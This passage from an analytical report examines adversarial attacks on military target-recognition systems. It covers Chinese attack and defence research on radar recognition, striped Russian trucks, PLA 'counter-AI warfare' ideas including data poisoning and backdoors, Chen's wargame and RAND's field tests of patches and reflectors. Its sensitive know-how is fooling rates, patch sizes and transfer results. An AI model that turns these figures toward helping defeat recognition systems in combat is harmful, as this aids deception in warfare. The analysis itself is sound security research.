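The most common explanation for the larger number of attack papers is that an attack needs to succeed only once, whereas a defence has to hold against every attack. This is true of publications, since fooling a single weak network is enough for an attack paper. It is less true in war, where an army hiding a tank may have to deceive several sensors on every pass, and one correct identification could give the tank away. The argument should also apply to photographs, but Sun and colleagues found more defences than attacks there.

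Attack papers may also be easier to publish. Testing this directly would require data on rejected papers, but there is a clue in the 2023 review, where Gao and colleagues observe that radar defences mainly borrow techniques from optical images. A researcher who adapts adversarial training to radar may therefore have little new to report, whereas one who designs attacks can use scattering centres, jamming signals and echoes in ways that have no equivalent in photography. Unlike the first explanation, this one would explain the difference between the two fields.

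Defenders need attacks for testing and training, so some surplus of attacks would be useful. But the defence studies in the 2023 tables hardly used the radar-specific attacks available by then. If researchers had developed those attacks mainly to test defences, more defenders would probably have used them. That purpose is more plausible for OTSA, which several later defence teams have tested against.

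Military interest in deception probably contributes too, especially to the work on jammers and coatings. But armed forces also want recognition software that works, and NUDT has produced several of the main Chinese defences and spent nearly two years on ATRNet-STAR. The number of open papers is also a poor measure of military priorities because it excludes secret work.

The field's age may matter as much as any of these. In 2022, Peng and colleagues still described research on the robustness of radar recognition as "quite restricted" compared with computer vision. Researchers in a new field often show that a problem exists before they develop defences. If that is the main reason, the ratio of attack to defence papers should fall over time, and the many defence papers since 2024 are consistent with this. But attack papers have also kept appearing, and only a new count of both could show whether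 the ratio has fallen.

### The balance outside China

No comparable count exists for other countries. The few American studies lean towards defence. The University of Southern California group followed its OTSA attack with a Bayesian detector and the compressed robust networks of ARMOR. The University of Arizona's voting method is also a defence. Inkawhich and colleagues, one of whom has also worked at the US Air Force's research laboratory, aim for robustness too. An earlier Southern California study on attacking a radar classifier and the Australian simulation of reflectors fall on the attack side.

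This suggests that the surplus of attack papers over defence papers may be larger in China. But half a dozen papers from a few groups are too few to establish it, because a single laboratory's change of subject could reverse the balance.

The weaknesses in testing also appear in American defence research. The American teams rely on MSTAR too, and the Arizona team computed its attacks on the undefended network. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes the whole field as "exceedingly dependent" on MSTAR and calls for more varied data.

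## What is known about real military systems

Armed forces rarely disclose how their recognition software works, let alone how it fails. No public source appears to give a measured fooling rate for an adversarial attack on a system in military service, in China or elsewhere. The evidence is indirect: news from the war in Ukraine, articles by Chinese officers and engineers, outsiders' interpretations of Chinese military writing, and a few studies of whether such attacks are feasible.

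### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In the closest battlefield case, Russian military vehicles carry vivid stripes that experts interpret as an attempt to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones, according to *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026), a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster that striped vehicles no longer look like the images used to train the drones' classifier. He expects any particular paint job to work only briefly. *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026), an article in a Croatian daily, reports that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

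The stripes are meant to fool a neural network, which brings them closer to the research than ordinary camouflage. But an adversarial pattern is computed by searching for one that fools a model, and anyone can paint bold stripes without doing that. Unfamiliar patterns can still interfere with detection somewhat, as the random patches did in the Australian car experiment. Judging whether the stripes work would require detection rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, which neither army has a reason to publish.

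In October, a Russian technology site reported on a Chinese camouflage modelled on the octopus that supposedly deceives both the eye and neural networks (Antipov, 2026, *Невидим для человека и для ИИ*, "Invisible to people and to AI"). The article is not evidence that any army uses the camouflage.

### Chinese authors on their own systems

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. NUDT was the most common affiliation. The affiliations also include a Shanghai institute that appears to be the one that produced the layered defence for aircraft recognition described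 earlier.

Some authors warn that neural networks trained on too little data generalise badly and are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Others fear that an enemy could contaminate the training data or deceive Chinese sensors with false targets and camouflage. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so the PLA has little combat data, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Some authors note that even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors. They also think it is impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

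These worries resemble the weaknesses of the published experiments, which used only a few vehicles and familiar ground. *Giving Precision Munitions 'Eyes' and a 'Brain'* (Barker, 2021), an earlier survey of 16 papers on military target recognition, found similar complaints. The recognisers in those papers identified military equipment more than 85 percent of the time, but the researchers cautioned that combat might present difficulties their tests had not covered, and several could not get enough images. Barker also notes that they relied heavily on public detectors such as YOLO, and suggests that the United States could study these for weaknesses. An attacker could conveniently use such a detector as a surrogate.

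Bresnick's study cannot show how common the specific fear of adversarial examples is, because its search terms combined AI and machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", not with "target recognition". Authors outside the PLA also may not know what it has built, and those who do know would be unlikely to write about it. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present shortcomings. This is reasonable, but it may treat some routine calls for more research as admissions of weakness.

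Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called for action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. This is a different fault from vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and it affects a different kind of system, so the report is not evidence of how well Chinese software recognises tanks.

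### An opponent's AI as a target

PLA writers also treat the enemy's AI as something to attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, an American article from 2025, describes a concept called "counter-AI warfare", which *PLA Daily* had set out that May. It has three parts:

- Attacks on data feed the enemy false or corrupted information. They include coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to radar, heat sensors and cameras.
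- Attacks on algorithms use specially made inputs to exploit a model's weak points.
- Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to flooding the enemy's sensors with electromagnetic noise.

The article also cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists adversarial attacks and backdoors among its techniques. Writers who discuss how the PLA should fight are therefore aware of the ideas in the technical papers. However, the article is an outsider's selection from Chinese sources, and a concept in a military newspaper may be a plan, a proposal or an attempt to impress.

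Defense One writes that the PLA is already putting these ideas into practice, but its examples involve ordinary decoys. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in Inner Mongolia, one side set out dummy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the dummies as targets. Its artillery gave away its positions by firing on them, and that side lost more than half of its firing units. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from false ones. Chinese companies also advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage against radar, infrared and visible light. The advertisements do not show what the PLA has bought, or whether anyone has tested the products against a neural network.

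### Why a decoy is not an adversarial example

A decoy imitates the kind of target a recogniser is trained to detect. A network that labels an inflatable missile launcher as a missile launcher is doing what its developers trained it to do, and a person might well label it the same way. An adversarial example exploits an error peculiar to the network, so it may fail on another network or on a person. A decoy also draws attention to something worthless, whereas most of the attacks described earlier disguise or hide something valuable.

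The success of the dummies at Zhurihe is not evidence that the AI was fragile, because they might have worked equally well against unaided human spotters. A useful test would compare an optimised pattern with a random one of the same size and material, as some of the laboratory studies did.

Decoys have a much longer record in war. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones that carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo so that they resemble armed drones. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Maurin worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, which gives Maurin a commercial interest in the subject. Maurin nevertheless calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers a proposal, "not an observed result",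 and expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples to learn to recognise a known fake.

Resistance to decoys also does not prove resistance to adversarial examples. TechRadar's *AI system could make stealth fighter heat signatures easier to detect*, from August 2026, reports that Chinese researchers built a model to recognise the heat of American stealth fighters. Flares reportedly failed to fool it, and it was over 90 percent accurate in laboratory tests. But developers can include flares, which are bright, hot objects, in the training data. An adversarial pattern would be a different test because it is computed against the model itself.

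### A wargame that assumed success

Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, a 2022 computer-vision workshop paper, makes the most direct Chinese argument for using adversarial examples in battle. Its only listed affiliation is the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institute of the state aircraft industry rather than a PLA university. The paper therefore shows interest within the defence industry but is not a statement of PLA plans.

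Chen divides an attack on a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) and adds up the time each takes. If AI speeds up most of the steps, an adversarial example that confuses the AI should slow them down again. Chen tested this in a commercial wargame in which one side sends a reconnaissance drone and F-35 fighters against an airfield. In one run, the drone could recognise the airfield perfectly. In the other, the airfield carried adversarial patterns:

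| | No adversarial patterns | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition coefficient | 1 | random, 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Outcome | target destroyed | attack abandoned |

In the second run the drone had to fly to within about three nautical miles to recognise the target, and air defences shot it down. But the wargame used no neural network. Chen set the recognition coefficient by hand, so the wargame only calculates what would follow if the patterns worked. Smoke or netting that reduced the coefficient equally would have produced the same result. Chen also reports only one run of each case, although the coefficient was random. The experiment shows how much a mission can depend on recognising its target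 at long range, but gives no evidence that adversarial examples could prevent that recognition.

### RAND's case against adversarial hiding

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined whether such attacks could be carried out in practice. Its scenario was an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from American optical, radar and signals-intelligence systems. The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than the academic literature implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and impractical means, and simpler methods often work better. It left decoys to later research.

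Their own test of the attacker's knowledge supports the first reason only weakly. They trained a small network to classify photographs of ten kinds of object, which it did with 73 percent accuracy, and attacked it with FGSM:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
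| Neither | 18% |

The attack was only ten percentage points less effective when the attacker knew nothing about the network. The RAND team suspects this was because the photographs were so alike that the attacker's stand-in network closely resembled the target. The result still shows that secrecy alone may not protect a network.

There is better evidence that these methods are impractical. The team filmed a Jeep from a drone in the high desert, with printed patches on the vehicle or along its route. Such patches had almost eliminated detection by three networks in edited images. In the desert, they disrupted detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding something from a distant sensor would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding moving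 vehicles this way.

In a radar test, researchers added the calculated echo of a one-foot corner reflector to the centre of vehicles in MSTAR scenes. A detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent, but retraining on images with the reflector raised it to 56 percent. The researchers add that a bright reflector would attract attention. They also argue that anyone with a transmitter able to insert false signals could deceive people as well as software, and so would have no reason to use noise that fools only AI.

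The retraining result has limited generality because the reflector was always in the same place, so the network had only one predictable obstruction to learn. In the NUDT test, training A-ConvNet on scatterers positioned by a search gave only partial protection. A weak, subtle jamming signal may be preferable to a crude one because it needs less power and might evade networks that detect jamming, but nobody has shown this with a working radar.

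RAND's only direct comparison between an adversarial attack and simpler methods used speech recordings. A network identified Mandarin speakers with 82 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent with the adversarial attack C&W, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a lower sampling rate. But the team had designed the C&W recordings to mislead software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. The comparison therefore put the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, and it provides little evidence about images of vehicles.

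### Unknown networks and unknown angles

Chinese research since then has weakened the argument that attackers know too little more than the argument that they lack the means to attack. NUDT's 2024 attacks were computed from simulated images alone and still succeeded up to about half the time, but the attackers edited pixels and knew the radar's viewing direction.

The Central South University group relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the viewing angle. It searched for a single set of surface properties that would work from every heading on a simulated T72, but it could test each change on the networks it was attacking. An unknown network and an unknown angle may compound each other's difficulty, and no published experiment appears to combine both with a real radar.

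The optical results partly support RAND's assessment. The Xi'an team's printed background transferred well between detectors, which is evidence against the idea that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector. But a full-scale version would cover nearly a third of an American football field and would be suitable only for parked aircraft.

RAND also dismissed radar-absorbing paint as too expensive for objects on the ground, but gave no price. Chinese companies now advertise coatings and nets, which is a reason to check that judgement again.

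### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues expect a system that combines several kinds of sensor to defeat most adversarial attacks, because each attack usually works on only one kind. Ordinary deception may be the greater danger to such a system, since a good inflatable vehicle with the right heat and radar signatures could register as real on every sensor at once.

Combining sensors badly can also cause failures when no enemy is interfering. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Of the car's camera, radar and lidar, two failed to identify the woman, who was walking a bicycle. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. RAND recommends that military systems keep a continuous record of each object, whatever its current label, instead of simply taking a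 vote among the sensors. Some of the writers covered in Bresnick's study say that the PLA still finds it difficult to merge data from radar, optical sensors and sonar, so it may not yet have this protection.

### Three looks and a majority vote

A defender with one sensor can look more than once. RAND calculates that if a patch hides a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second will still recognise it every 3.3 seconds on average. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated.

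Radar gives far fewer looks. Suppose it takes three images, and the system accepts the label that at least two of them support. If each look has an independent probability p of being fooled, the probability that at least two are fooled is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Earlier experiments produced rates of 25.7 percent for scatterers transferred between networks and 69.1 percent for SAIPAS's four reflectors when the direction was unknown.

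| | p = 0.257 | p = 0.691 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three looks fooled | 16% | 77% |
| At least three of five looks fooled | 11% | 82% |
| All three of three looks fooled | 2% | 33% |

Voting helps the defender when the attack usually fails, and helps the attacker when it usually succeeds. The dividing line is 50 percent.

The looks are probably not independent, because the same network sees the same vehicle with the same reflectors each time. The Central South simulation fooled ResNet50 on every image of the BRDM2 and none of the BTR60, so extra looks would not have changed either result. Correlation can even make voting harmful where the table suggests it helps. If an attack fooled the network three times in four on a third of vehicles and never on the others, it would succeed on 25 percent of single looks but 28 percent of majority votes.

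Images taken from different directions should be less alike, and the attack might fail completely on some of them. The 25.7 percent rate comes from scatterers computed separately for each image, and a fixed arrangement that works in one image may have no effect in the next.

Misclassified looks may also have different wrong labels. If one image of a tank is labelled "truck", another "bulldozer" and the third "tank", two looks are wrong but no label has a majority. If the errors fell equally and independently on two wrong classes, a wrong label would get a majority 9 percent of the time at the lower rate and 55 percent at the higher one. With nine wrong classes, those figures would fall to 2 and 15 percent. Errors from the NUDT scatterer attack mostly fell into two to five classes for each vehicle, so the true figure at each rate would probably lie between these estimates.

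Whether disagreement helps the defender depends on what the system does next. If it sends conflicting labels to an analyst, the attack has drawn attention to the vehicle. If it reports a tank only when most looks agree, the tank escapes notice. The defender could report a tank whenever the system identifies one in any of the three looks, which would cut the attacker's chance of success to 2 or 33 percent under independence. But if the system mistakes 10 percent of harmless vehicles for tanks in a single look, it would raise a false alarm for 27 percent of them over three independent looks.
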